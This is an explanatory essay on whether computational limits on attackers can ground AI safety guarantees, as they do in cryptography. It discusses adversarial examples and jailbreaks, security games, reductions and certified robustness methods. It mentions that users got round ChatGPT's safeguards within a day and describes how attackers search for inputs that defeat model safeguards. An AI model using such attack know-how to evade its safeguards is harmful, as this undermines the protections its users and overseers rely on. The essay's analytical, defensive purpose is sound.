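# Computationally bounded attacker models as a basis for AI safety guarantees

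## What it means to be safe against a limited attacker

A computationally bounded attacker model assumes a limit on how much computing an adversary can do. The idea comes from cryptography. A thief with enough time could try every possible key to an encrypted message, so designers make keys so long that nobody has the time. Since about 2018, machine learning researchers have asked whether guarantees about AI systems could rely on the same assumption. A system might be safe to use even though some inputs make it misbehave, because no one has enough computing power to find them.

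The systems in question range from image classifiers to chatbots. A classifier should not misread a road sign after someone has put a few stickers on it, and a chatbot should refuse to help with a weapon however cleverly the user words the request. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a model handles it wrongly. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce output its safeguards are meant to prevent. Attackers looking for either can often try as many times as they like, and they can now have capable AI systems do the searching. A guarantee therefore needs an attacker model, a statement of what the attacker knows, what they may change, what they can compute and how often they may try.

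### Existing and being findable

Take a classifier h, a program that assigns a label to each input. Let x be an input, y its correct label and x' a changed version of x. Let d(x, x') be the distance between the two, and let b be the perturbation budget, the largest distance the attacker model allows. The classifier has information-theoretic robustness if, apart from a small share ε of cases, no adversarial example exists within the budget:

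Pr [ some x' has d(x, x') ≤ b and h(x') ≠ y ] ≤ ε

It has computational robustness against a class C of attackers if adversarial examples may exist but no member of the class finds them more than rarely:

for every attacker A in C: Pr [ x' = A(x) has d(x, x') ≤ b and h(x') ≠ y ] ≤ ε

Both probabilities run over a random draw of x and y, and the one with A in it also runs over any random choices A makes. An attacker with unlimited computation returns a bad x' whenever one exists, so the two formulas are equivalent if C includes such an attacker. Otherwise, a classifier can be computationally robust even when adversarial examples lie all around its inputs. In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) formally defined the computational version and wrote that earlier work on provable robustness had concentrated on ruling out the existence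 of adversarial examples.

The budget b needs a measure of distance. Garg and colleagues mostly use the Hamming distance, which counts the positions at which two strings differ. For images, researchers often cap how much any single pixel may change. Even with a budget of ten bits, a 1,000-bit input has about 2.7 × 10^23 allowed variants, far too many to test one by one. Attackers seldom search that way, however, so the number of variants is weak evidence of how hard an attack is. The budget is also a modelling choice that may not match what attackers do. Chatbots, for example, often have no such limit because the user may type anything.

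### The security game

Cryptographers usually state computational guarantees as a game between a challenger, who represents the system and its designers, and an attacker. In Garg and colleagues' game for a classifier h, the challenger trains h on randomly drawn examples, then draws a fresh example and gives the attacker its input x and label y. The attacker may run h on other inputs and draw more examples from the same source, then returns a changed input x'. The attacker wins if x' is within the budget and h labels it wrongly. In their version, h may also output a special symbol to flag tampering, and the attacker loses if h outputs it for x'.

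The classifier's risk is the highest probability of winning that any attacker in the class can achieve. An attacker who returns x unchanged wins whenever h misclassifies x, so the risk is at least the ordinary error rate. The quantity of interest is how much the risk exceeds that rate. In a stronger variant, the attacker can read the inner workings of h ("white-box" access) as well as run it.

The attacker settles on a method before the challenger draws the example. If the example came first, then whenever a bad x' existed, some very short program would win because it had that x' written into it. Definitions in cryptography have had a related problem. In *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete*, Bernstein and Lange (2013) argued that the set of all algorithms taking at most 2^b steps (their b is an exponent, unrelated to the budget) is a poor model of what an attacker can carry out, partly because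 it includes programs that exist mathematically but that nobody knows how to write.

As long as the challenger's part in such a game is quick to run, anyone who claims to have an attack can prove it by playing the game and winning more often than the guarantee allows.

### Kinds of limit

The strongest guarantee holds against an attacker with unlimited computing power. Theoretical cryptography mostly assumes a polynomial-time attacker, whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem or key. Other models set a specific limit on the number of operations or queries, where each query lets the attacker submit an input and see the result. The game in *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018), for example, stops once the attacker has submitted more than a set number of candidates. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) defines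 the robustness of a Go-playing program as the least computing power needed to train an opponent that beats it at a stated rate. Researchers can only find upper bounds on that figure, because nobody can try every way of training an opponent.

Some limits concern the attacker's method. A gradient-based attacker calculates how the model's error changes with the input, then alters the input in small steps that increase the error. Projected gradient descent is the standard version. For human attackers, the limit is effort, meaning how many people tried, for how long, and how skilled they were. The attacker's knowledge is separate from these limits. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack against it, whatever the limit on computing.

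These limits can't all be ranked from weak to strong, so safety against one limited attacker doesn't always imply safety against another. An unbounded attacker is stronger than all the others, but an attacker with a supercomputer and three tries is neither stronger nor weaker than one with a laptop and a million tries. People and gradient search can also each quickly find attacks that the other would miss. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) notes that simple gradient methods break the defences of image classifiers far more effectively than people could, while expert humans have routinely beaten the existing automated attacks on language models. Months of failed gradient search against a chatbot are therefore weak evidence about what people will find.

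Polynomial time is also hard to place in any such order. In the textbook chapter *Basing Cryptography on Intractable Computations*, Rosulek points out that a program taking n^1000 steps counts as polynomial even though nobody could ever run it, while one taking n^(log log log n) steps does not count, even though it would be fast at any realistic n.

### Growth rates and actual numbers

The textbook *Introduction to Modern Cryptography*, by Jonathan Katz and Yehuda Lindell, distinguishes two ways of writing a computing limit into a guarantee. Concrete security uses specific numbers t and ε. A scheme is (t, ε)-secure if no attacker doing at most t units of work has more than a probability ε of breaking it. Asymptotic security uses a parameter n, roughly the length of the key, which the designer can increase. It requires every polynomial-time attacker's chance of success to become negligible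 as n grows, which means that for each of the fractions 1/n, 1/n^2, 1/n^3 and so on, the chance eventually drops below that fraction and stays below it.

An asymptotic security claim implies nothing about any particular value of the security parameter n. Katz and Lindell illustrate this with a hypothetical scheme that is asymptotically secure. An attacker who works for n^3 minutes breaks it with probability 2^40 × 2^-n, which is negligible in the technical sense. At n = 40, that attacker is certain to succeed after about six weeks. At n = 50, three months' work gives roughly one chance in a thousand, and at n = 500 the chance is 2^-460.

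Being able to increase the security parameter n is still useful. In another invented example from the same book, everyone's computers become four times as fast, and the honest users double n from 80 to 160. They wait no longer than before, but the attacker, with the same new machines, now needs more than 13 weeks instead of about three and has a far smaller chance of success. A trained neural network has no obvious equivalent of n. A company deploys one fixed model and needs to know about that model, not a family of ever larger ones. Bellare (1999) made a similar complaint about cryptography in *Practice-Oriented Provable-Security*, arguing that practitioners want to know how many cycles of computation a scheme will withstand, which polynomial bounds capture only loosely.

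Here is a concrete claim worked through. A key of 128 bits has 2^128 possible values. An attacker makes 2^80 different guesses and knows at once when one is right. The probability of success is

2^80 / 2^128 = 2^-48,

or about one in 280 trillion. Rosulek puts prices on such computations, using what Amazon charged for cloud computing in October 2018, and at those prices 2^80 processor cycles cost a little over four billion dollars. A real guess takes many cycles, so the true bill would be higher (special-purpose hardware would bring it down again). To reach an even chance the attacker would need 2^127 guesses, which is 2^47 times as many.

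This calculation assumes that the attacker can do no better than guess. Rosulek notes that many schemes with keys of λ bits have attacks that take only 2^(λ/2) steps. Against a 128-bit key, such an attack takes 2^64 steps, which costs about $65,000 at one cycle per step. The scheme's security therefore depends on whether a shortcut exists. Many defences of AI systems fall far short of cryptographic security anyway. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in 24 hours should not be considered secure in the cryptographer's sense, even if most attackers would not spend that long.

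### One-way functions, signatures and reductions

Nobody has proved that any cipher in everyday use has no shortcut for breaking it. So cryptographers rely on hardness assumptions, which are unproved claims that no attacker within stated limits can solve a given mathematical problem. The most basic is that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to undo. For example, a computer can multiply two large primes in an instant, but every published method for recovering the primes from the product takes an ordinary computer vastly longer. "Hard" here means hard on randomly chosen cases, because a problem with a few very hard cases and many easy ones is no use for making keys.

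A proof that one-way functions exist would also prove that P does not equal NP, meaning that some problems whose solutions are quick to check are not quick to solve. Whether P equals NP was still unresolved in December 2026, and the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that he expected no proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". He also noted that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, which is another example of the gap between asymptotic and concrete claims. A proof that P and NP differ would not be enough to prove that one-way functions exist, because it might show only that some problems are hard in the worst case.

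An attacker can check a candidate adversarial example quickly, by running the classifier once and measuring a distance. If there were a fast method for finding anything that can be checked quickly, an attacker could use it to find any adversarial example that exists, and computational robustness would add nothing to information-theoretic robustness.

Digital signatures are the standard example of a tool that is safe only in the computational sense. The signer uses a private key to sign a message, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. In the security game, the attacker may ask for signatures on any messages and wins by producing a valid signature on any other message. Such signatures exist, and an unbounded attacker can find one by trying every possible string against the public key. The guarantee is only that no polynomial-time attacker wins with more than negligible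 probability. If one-way functions exist, so do signature schemes with this property, and Garg and colleagues used such a scheme to build a classifier that is safe in the same limited sense.

A reduction links the hardness of a problem to the safety of a system by proving that anyone who breaks the system could be used to solve the problem. Bellare describes it as a wrapper. Suppose someone has a program that breaks a protocol built on RSA, a widely used encryption function that is easy to compute and apparently hard to undo without the private key. The reduction shows how to put a little extra code around that program so that the two together undo RSA. If nobody can undo RSA, the program cannot exist. The designer then only has to ask whether RSA can be undone, instead of imagining every possible attack on the protocol.

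Damgård's *A “proof-reading” of some issues in cryptography* lists limits of proving a system secure by reduction from a hard problem. The proof rests on an assumption that remains unproved. It also holds only within a particular attacker model, which may not cover an attacker who can measure radiation from the decryption equipment. Finally, reductions differ in how efficiently they turn an attack into a solution to the hard problem. If an attack that takes time T yields a solution in about time T, the reduction is tight, and a problem that needs 2^80 steps gives a system that takes about 2^80 steps to break. If the solution takes time T^2, the same problem guarantees only that an attack needs 2^40 steps, which a 4 GHz desktop processor can perform in under five minutes.

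A loose reduction doesn't mean that an attack needing so little computation exists, and Damgård defends even loose reductions. His example is an older standard for RSA encryption, which Daniel Bleichenbacher broke through a flaw in the protocol, without making any progress against RSA itself. Any reduction to RSA, however loose, would have ruled out an attack of that kind. In Damgård's experience, most design errors likewise let an attacker bypass the hard problem.

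### Three positions

People who want guarantees for AI systems have three options. They can accept that bad inputs exist and assume, as cryptographers do, that finding them is too hard for attackers within stated computational limits. They can accept only certificates, which are checkable proofs or statistical bounds that hold regardless of the attacker's computing power. Or they can measure the effort an attack takes, in computation, queries or hours of skilled work, and use that to judge how safe the system is.

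## The case for relying on an attacker's limits, as cryptography does

Cryptographers assume that attackers have limited computing power because a theorem from 1949 leaves them little choice. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, asked what it would take for an eavesdropper to learn nothing at all from a ciphertext, the encrypted form of a message. He called this perfect secrecy. For every message M and ciphertext E, the probability of M must be the same before and after the eavesdropper sees E:

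Pr [ M | E ] = Pr [ M ]

Shannon proved that perfect secrecy requires at least as many keys as possible messages. Under any one key, different messages must give different ciphertexts, or the recipient could not decrypt them, so there are at least as many ciphertexts as messages. Under perfect secrecy, any message could have produced any of these ciphertexts, since otherwise seeing one would rule some message out. Each key turns a given message into a single ciphertext, so producing all these ciphertexts from that message takes at least as many keys as ciphertexts.

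Against an attacker with unlimited computing power, encryption is secure only if the key is as long as the message and is never reused. Two people who want to exchange a gigabyte of video would first have to exchange a gigabyte of key. Garg and colleagues point out that every scheme that encrypts long messages with a short key fails against such an attacker, so these schemes can be secure only if the attacker's computing power is limited.

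A large number of keys does not prove that a cipher is hard to break. A cipher that replaces each letter with another has about 4 × 10^26 keys, and a machine testing a million keys a second would need about six trillion years, on average, to find the right one. Yet people solve such ciphers by hand, because they can guess one letter at a time and check each guess against how often letters occur in English. Shannon described two ways to gain confidence that a cipher has no such shortcut. One was to study all the general methods of attack and build a cipher that resists them. The other was to build the cipher so that breaking it would require solving a problem already known to be laborious, which is what a reduction shows.

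In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed public-key cryptography, in which anyone may know the encryption key but only the recipient holds the decryption key. *The Swift-Boating of Modern Cryptography* (2007), a blog post defending the field against its critics, notes that researchers had already invented public-key cryptography in classified work. Even very long keys can't protect public-key encryption from an unbounded attacker, who can encrypt every possible message with the public key until one matches the ciphertext.

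Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali defined semantic security in 1984. An encryption scheme is semantically secure if anything a polynomial-time attacker can work out about a message from its ciphertext, they could work out almost as well without it. This definition adds a computing limit to Shannon's condition. It rules out any public-key scheme that always turns the same message into the same ciphertext, because an attacker could encrypt "yes" and "no" and see which one matched. In *Mathematical Foundations of Modern Cryptography*, Goldwasser describes the wider programme as re-examining classical problems with the number of computational steps as the crucial parameter.

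Earlier definitions of secure encryption were too weak. Goldreich (2006), in *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, recalls one that required only that nobody could recover the secret key. A cipher that ignores its key and sends the message unchanged meets that definition. Another required only that nobody could recover the whole message, so a scheme could meet it while leaving the first half readable.

### A reduction, step by step

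Full Domain Hash, a way of signing messages with RSA, has a security proof short enough to follow in full. *The Exact Security of Digital Signatures* (Bellare and Rogaway, 1996) calculates how much weaker the proven security of the signatures is than the assumed hardness of inverting RSA.

The signer publishes a number N, the product of two large secret primes, and an exponent e. Anyone can compute f(x) = x^e mod N, the remainder when x^e is divided by N. The signer can easily undo f using a private exponent d, but doing so appears infeasible for everyone else. A hash function H scrambles a message M of any length into a number below N. The signature on M is the number x for which f(x) = H(M), and anyone can check it by computing both sides.

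The hardness assumption is only about RSA, and it holds that no program running within time t', given N, e and a random target y, has a probability above ε' of finding an x such that f(x) = y.

Suppose a program, called a forger, wins the security game for signatures with probability ε. It can request both signatures and hash values, and it makes q requests in total. The proof treats the hash function H as a random oracle, an idealised function that returns a fresh random number for each new message and the same number whenever that message is repeated. The forger has to request every hash value it uses, so whoever runs it can choose the answers.

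A second program, the inverter, receives N, e and y and runs the forger as follows.

1. It gives the forger N and e as if they were a real signer's public key. It also picks a random number j between 1 and q and keeps it secret.
2. When the forger requests the hash of its i-th message, the inverter picks a random number r_i and returns f(r_i). The exception is message number j, for which it returns y.
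3. When the forger requests a signature on message i, the inverter returns r_i. This signature is valid, because f(r_i) is the hash value it gave out. If the forger wants a signature on message j, the inverter gives up.
4. When the forger outputs its forgery x, the inverter outputs x too. If the forgery is for message j, then f(x) = y, and the inverter has solved the RSA problem.

In a toy case with N = 33 and e = 3, the inverter can sign a message without the private exponent by choosing the signature first. It picks r = 5, computes 5^3 = 125, and divides by 33 to get the remainder 26. It then gives the forger 26 as the message's hash. If the forger later requests a signature on that message, the inverter returns 5, which passes the check.

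The forger sees only random numbers of the right kind, so it can't tell the inverter from a real signer and has no clue to j. The chance that it forges a signature on message j is therefore at least ε/q. By assumption, the inverter's chance of success is at most ε', so

ε ≤ q × ε'

Suppose no program within the time limit inverts RSA with probability above 2^-100, and the forger makes 2^40 requests. The forger then succeeds with probability at most 2^40 × 2^-100 = 2^-60, or about one in a billion billion. The inverter does roughly one RSA computation per request, so the bound covers only forgers whose running time, plus those 2^40 computations, stays within the limit.

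### What the lost factor costs

An attacker can compute hash values on their own machines, so a cautious designer allows for a great many. Bellare and Rogaway allowed for 2^60 hash computations and 2^30 signatures. If the chance of inverting RSA is 2^-61, the upper bound on the chance of forgery is then about one half, which gives no assurance. The designer must therefore use a larger modulus, which makes every signature slower to compute. By 1996 estimates, Full Domain Hash needed a modulus of 3,447 bits to give the guarantee that a scheme provably as hard to forge as RSA is to invert would give with 1,024.

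Coron's *On the exact security of Full Domain Hash* gives a better proof for the same scheme. The inverter returns y × f(r_i) instead of f(r_i) with a small fixed probability, which hides the target y in many of the hash values. A forgery on any of those messages lets the inverter recover the answer by dividing out r_i. The lost factor falls to about 2.7 times the number of signatures, however many hash values the attacker computes. The signer controls the number of signatures and can refuse to sign more than 2^30 messages. With that limit and a 2^-100 chance of inverting RSA, the bound improves from about 2^-40 to below 2^-68 without any change to the scheme, so most of the original loss came from the proof. Coron later published a proof that the remaining loss was unavoidable, but Kakvi and Kiltz found in *Optimal Security Proofs for Full Domain Hash, Revisited* that his argument holds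 only for a special class of functions.

Bellare and Rogaway preferred to change the scheme. Their version mixes a random string into each message before hashing, so the inverter can use every forgery. This replaces the multiplied loss with a small added term that shrinks as the random string and a hash value inside the signature get longer. They gave the term exactly, so anyone can check it. At their illustrative length of 128 bits each, and with 2^60 hash requests, the term is about 2 per cent. Reducing it to 2^-61 takes about 184 bits each.

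### Why people trust the assumptions

The inverter needs only that the forger produces forgeries, so the bound applies to any forger that respects the limits and treats the hash function as a black box, whether it is built on number theory, machine learning or an idea nobody has had yet. Testing cannot give that coverage. Goldreich argues that attackers act after the designer has finished, and usually in ways the designer did not expect. In his view, a designer can justify assumptions about an attacker's computing ability, but never about their strategy.

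Only a single mathematical statement remains in doubt, and it is much simpler than the system built on it. Goldreich's example is the zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. When the definition first appeared, researchers wondered whether such proofs existed for any hard problem, and he thinks uninformed intuition still suggests that they don't. We have reason to believe in them because a theorem shows that they exist if one-way functions do, and people have good intuitions about processes that, like these functions, are easy to run and hard to reverse.

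The evidence for the assumption itself is a record of failed attacks. Able people have tried publicly to break RSA since the 1970s, and success would have made them famous. Such a record counts as evidence only if people know what to attack. The linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even when the enemy has everything except the key. Cryptographers still follow this principle, so outsiders can study a design without learning any secret. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) chose AES, the standard cipher for bulk data, through an open competition in which entrants attacked each other's designs. It has run a similar contest for algorithms that should resist quantum computers. AI systems have now joined the search for attacks and have weakened at least one candidate for standardisation.

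Failed attempts to solve a problem are stronger evidence that it is hard when more people have tried and had more to gain. *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2019) describes a growing habit of basing protocols on new, contrived problems that nobody outside the original paper has reason to study. If solving the problem doesn't break the protocol, the protocol's promoters can quickly publish another proof based on a slightly different problem, and the person who solved the first one has wasted their time. When researchers did study such problems, several turned out to be much easier than claimed. One encryption scheme's parameters were supposed to require 2^80 steps to break, but attackers recovered the private keys in 5 minutes for one set of parameters and 30 minutes for another. Attackers broke another scheme, meant to require 2^128 steps, in seconds. These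 cases aren't evidence against RSA, but they show that the assumption "problem X is hard" is much better supported for some problems than for others.

Cryptographers also plan for being somewhat wrong. AES scrambles data in 10, 12 or 14 rounds depending on the key length, and an attack on a seven-round version still requires 2^105 encryptions of messages the attacker has chosen. Protocols include checks that no proof requires. Koblitz and Menezes describe a designer who modified an older key-exchange protocol and removed one such check because his proof did not seem to need it. Some versions of the new protocol were then vulnerable to the attack the check was meant to stop.

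When an algorithm's security margin runs out, users can replace it and keep the rest of the system. Websites have changed ciphers and hash functions several times and are now moving to quantum-resistant schemes. Replacement doesn't protect secrets that an attacker recorded under the old cipher, but it secures new messages and lets the owner of a signing key switch to a new one.

### The Koblitz–Menezes dispute

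Neal Koblitz, one of the inventors of elliptic-curve cryptography, and Alfred Menezes are the best-known critics of this approach. In *Another look at "provable security"*, Koblitz and Menezes (2007) argued that the theorem-and-proof style of mathematics often has limited relevance to the security of real systems and leads to confusing papers. Goldreich, who had written a two-volume textbook in that style, called their claims "utterly wrong". In a later letter, he recalled thinking that the journal should publish their article only as a position paper. Koblitz and Menezes refused to label it as one in the title, so the editor-in-chief did so in a preface. In *My take on the Koblitz affair*, Aaronson (2007) joked that computer scientists should feel honoured to receive the contempt mathematicians once reserved for physicists. He recommended Damgård's paper as the best place to start.

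Much of the criticism concerns the factors lost in security reductions. Lattice-based schemes, the leading candidates to replace RSA, have a theorem stating that breaking an average case is as hard as solving the hardest case of a related problem. Koblitz and Menezes report that, for one reasonable choice of parameters, the reduction behind this theorem loses a factor of 2^504. A loss that large leaves no guarantee for any usable system. In practice, confidence in these schemes comes from failed attempts to solve the average case directly.

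The loss in a reduction can also reflect a real weakness. MQDSS, a signature scheme in the second round of NIST's quantum-resistant competition, had an asymptotic reduction, and its designers chose key sizes based on the best known attacks on the underlying problem, as if the reduction lost nothing. In 2019 two researchers showed how to forge a signature in 2^95 operations instead of the intended 2^128. Their attack did not contradict the theorem, which did not cover any particular key size.

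A guarantee weakens further as the number of users grows. An attacker willing to forge anyone's signature may get a separate chance against each public key for little extra work. If the bound on the attacker's chance of success is 2^-60 for one user, it is about 2^-30, or one in a billion, for a billion users. Koblitz and Menezes note that the classic definitions of encryption and signatures considered a single user.

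Goldreich's reply is that polynomial time is a convenient convention, not essential to the theory. A more careful treatment states all the resources and shows how much security each reduction loses. Bellare and Rogaway did this for signatures, and it answers the objection wherever someone has done the arithmetic and chosen key sizes to match. Even then, the arithmetic can be wrong. In 2006 Bellare published a proof for a widely used method of authenticating messages and concluded that, with a common hash function of the time, it was safe up to about 2^60 queries. Because he had given a specific figure, Koblitz and Menezes were able to find a mistake in it. They found that his reduction used a pair of messages that exists but that nobody knows how to find, so he had to assume that the hash function resists attackers who have such unfindable help. Allowing for those attackers reduced the guarantee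 to at most 2^30 queries.

Wrong definitions have done more damage in practice. The encryption method in TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, was twice proved secure in a model that left out a weakness attackers later exploited. The 2001 proof left out padding, the filler that brings a message up to a standard length. Two years later attackers recovered parts of a message by sending altered ciphertexts and observing whether the server rejected them for bad padding or for another reason. The designers then made the two kinds of rejection take nearly the same time. A 2011 proof for the revised version assumed that a rejection reveals nothing about its cause, but a 2013 attack exploited the small difference in timing that remained. The 2018 version of TLS dropped that encryption method.

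A security proof published in 2009 for Bluetooth, the standard for connecting nearby devices, did not match the real protocol. To agree on a key, two devices exchange points on a curve, and their owner compares short codes on the two screens. The proof assumed that the codes depended on both coordinates of each point, but in the real protocol they depended on only one. In 2018, attackers changed the other coordinate and learned the key a quarter of the time. Koblitz and Menezes (2011) had already concluded, in *Another Look at Security Definitions*, that even elegant definitions miss many types of attack.

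Goldreich accepts that definitions can fail, but he doesn't blame the proofs. When early encryption schemes broke, he argues, they had met their definitions, and the definitions were bad. He thinks unpredictable attackers call for more rigour, because a vague statement of what could go wrong will always leave something out. Koblitz and Menezes partly agree, granting that proofs impose discipline and rule out whole categories of attack, so testers can look elsewhere. The TLS attacks all fell outside the model in use at the time, and anyone who read the definitions could have seen that they omitted timing. But few users read definitions, and the researcher who wrote the proof had assured them in 2001 that existing implementations were safe.

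Timing is one side channel, a physical or practical leak of information. Others include power consumption, radio emissions and error messages. Theorists have tried to bring side channels into the model by assuming a limit on the leak, for example that no more than half the bits of a private key get out. Koblitz and Menezes ask how anyone could know that a real device stays within that limit. They think a general model of side channels is hopeless and recommend practical countermeasures, which can conflict with each other. For example, adding dummy steps to hide timing can help an attacker who deliberately causes faults, because a fault during a dummy step doesn't change the result, which reveals that the step was a dummy. A reduction limits only attacks through the channels that the definition lists, so engineers have to deal with the others.

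The two sides swap roles on idealised hash functions. Koblitz and Menezes defend the random oracle, because after more than two decades the only insecure schemes that had been proved secure with it were artificial ones built for that purpose. Goldreich would like to abolish it. He considers it a useful sanity check that people have mistaken for evidence about real systems. Leurent and Nguyen give his worry some support in *How Risky is the Random-Oracle Model?* They studied the hash functions that had been proposed for schemes like Full Domain Hash and found all of them weaker than the ideal. One of these functions has 1,024-bit outputs, and finding a message with a given hash takes about 2^67 steps. An attacker can therefore forge a signature without breaking RSA, by picking any x, computing f(x), and finding a message whose hash is f(x). The worked reduction above does not cover this attacker,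 who exploits the internal structure of the hash function.

A different hash function would fix that particular weakness. *On the Instantiability of Hash-and-Sign RSA Signatures* (2012) proves, without relying on the ideal, that this type of signature is secure under the ordinary RSA assumption, provided that the designer fixes the maximum number of signatures in advance.

Some proofs are wrong. The proof for a popular way of preparing messages for RSA encryption contained a gap that nobody noticed for seven years. An encryption scheme published with a proof in 2004 became an international standard in 2009, and practical attacks on it appeared in 2018. Koblitz and Menezes blame rushed conference reviewing and appendices that referees don't have to read. Goldreich regards such mistakes as normal in science and says that schemes based on intuition have failed far more often, though he gives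 no count. Checking a proof by computer can remove errors in its derivation, but it doesn't fix a model that leaves out the channel the attacker uses.

### What an AI safety claim would need

Goldreich on one side and Koblitz and Menezes on the other agree that a proper claim needs clear goals, clear assumptions and a rigorous argument that the assumptions imply the goals. Koblitz and Menezes also ask for an exact description of the system and an honest interpretation of the theorem. The table compares RSA signatures with the classifier that Garg and colleagues built from digital signatures, and with a claim a developer might want to make about a chatbot.

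| | RSA signatures | Garg and colleagues' classifier | "The model never causes harm" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Winning condition** | A valid signature on a message the signer never signed | A changed input, within the budget, that gets a wrong label and no tampering flag | None that anyone could check |
| **Attacker's limits** | Running time and number of requests | Polynomial time | None stated |
| **Assumption** | RSA is hard to undo, and the hash function behaves like a random one | One-way functions exist | None, or the claim itself |
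| **Reduction** | Turns a forger into a program that undoes RSA | Turns an attacker into a signature forger | None known |

The challenger in a security game has to decide quickly whether the attacker won. Harm is a poor winning condition because it depends on what people do with an answer, perhaps weeks later, and on how several harmless-looking answers fit together. A developer could instead use a narrower condition, such as a fixed test for whether a text contains working instructions for any weapon on a list. The guarantee would then cover only what the test detects, so an attacker who obtained the instructions in a form the test missed would not count as having won. Similarly, a cipher that leaves half the message readable can satisfy a bad definition of secrecy.

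It is harder to find a suitable assumption about what attackers cannot do. "No one with a week of computing time can jailbreak this model" is precise enough to be refuted, but it only restates the safety claim. Koblitz and Menezes quote a warning from Goldwasser and Yael Kalai that cryptography could reach the absurd point of assuming that the scheme itself is secure. Such an assumption also lacks the history of failed attacks that makes people trust RSA. Everyone who has tried to break RSA has worked on the same problem, whereas a developer may replace a model within months, and failed attacks on the old model are only indirect evidence about its successor. Developers who keep a model's weights secret also prevent the kind of outside study that Kerckhoffs's principle allows.

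The inverter in the RSA proof succeeded because it could imitate the signer without the private key and hide the problem it had to solve among its answers. A similar reduction for a chatbot would require building a hard problem into the model's behaviour so that every successful jailbreak revealed the solution. Ordinary training does not do this, so a person can jailbreak a chatbot without solving a hard mathematical problem.

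Narrower claims about AI systems can meet all the requirements for a cryptographic guarantee. Suppose an AI assistant prepares payments, and a separate, simple program carries out a payment only if the account owner has digitally signed its exact amount and recipient. An attacker wins by getting a payment through that the owner never signed. If the assistant cannot access the private key and the program works as described, the attacker must forge a signature to win, even with full control of the assistant. The guarantee does not cover an assistant that persuades the owner to sign a bad payment.

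## The case for certificates that hold against any attacker

Chatbot developers have no hardness assumption to rely on, but a certificate does not need one. If it correctly proves that no adversarial example exists within the perturbation budget, neither more computing power nor a new search method will help the attacker find one. By contrast, a bound on the computation an attack requires may need revising whenever someone finds a better algorithm, and AI systems now help to find them.

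The main argument for insisting on certificates is that defences without them have a poor record. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, recall that stronger attacks broke most of the methods proposed for training image classifiers to resist attack. A failed attack shows only that one method of search found nothing. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, make the same point about chatbots, noting that users got round ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation beforehand. They also compare AI with civil engineering, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade.

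### Checking every input within the budget

A certificate for a linear classifier, the simplest kind, takes one line of arithmetic. The classifier multiplies each number in the input by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and chooses between two labels by the sign of the total. The boundary between the labels is flat, so the straight-line distance from an input to the boundary is the absolute value of the total divided by the length of the weight vector. With weights 3 and 4 and a total of 10, the distance is 10 / √(3² + 4²) = 2. Any change to the input shorter than 2 leaves the label the same, and some change just longer than 2 reverses it.

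Neural networks are harder to check because their boundaries bend. Many use ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. For any fixed pattern of active and inactive units, the whole network is linear, so finding the worst input is easy. Exact verification works through these patterns, ruling out many at a time, until it finds an adversarial example or proves none exists. But a network with 300 units has up to 2^300 patterns. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues knew of no exact method that could handle more than about 100,000 units, and even networks of that size had to be trained in a way that limited what they could learn.

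Bound propagation gives up exactness for speed. It calculates lower and upper bounds on each unit's value, layer by layer, that hold for any input within the budget. The input gets a certificate if the correct label's score is higher than every other label's even in the worst case these bounds allow. The ranges are usually too wide, because the method does not fully track how units depend on each other. Suppose an input lies between 0.4 and 0.6, two units both copy it, and the output is the first unit minus the second plus 0.1. The true output is always 0.1. But the ranges allow the first unit to be 0.4 while the second is 0.6, which would make the output −0.1, so the method cannot certify that the output is positive. Because the ranges are never too narrow, an input with a certificate has no adversarial example within the budget, though an input without one may also be safe.

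Another approach limits how fast a network's scores can change as its input changes. If the correct label leads by 3 points and the lead cannot shrink by more than 2 points per unit of distance, no input change smaller than 1.5 units can alter the label. Engineers can build this limit, called a Lipschitz bound, into every layer. *LipNeXt* (2026) extends the design to models with a billion parameters.

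### Randomized smoothing

Cohen and colleagues found a way to certify a classifier without analysing its insides. Take any classifier f and add random noise to the input many times. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f gives most often:

g(x) = the label c with the highest Pr [ f(x + noise) = c ]

The noise is Gaussian, which means that each number in it comes independently from a bell curve, here with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Two earlier papers had proposed the technique and proved weaker guarantees for it. Cohen and colleagues proved the strongest guarantee possible. Suppose f gives the label A to noisy copies of x with probability p, and p is more than one half. Then g gives the label A to every input whose straight-line distance from x is less than

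R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it, turning a share back into a number of standard deviations. (The general formula is half of σ × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), where q is an upper bound on the probability of any other label. Setting q = 1 − p gives the simpler version.)

To see why this holds, picture the noisy copies as a cloud centred on x. An attacker who changes x moves the whole cloud by the same amount. All we know about f is that it answers A on a share p of the original cloud, so we have to allow for the f that would do worst on the shifted one. That f has a share 1 − p of wrong answers to place, and it does most damage by placing them where the shift raises the probability most, on the far side of the cloud in the direction of the attack. Its boundary is then a flat wall at right angles to the attack, at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p)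 from x. If the attacker moves the centre of the cloud by a distance s towards the wall, the probability of A falls to

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − s/σ )

This probability stays above one half until the centre reaches the boundary, at s = σΦ⁻¹(p). The argument holds however the attacker chose the change, so more computing power does not help.

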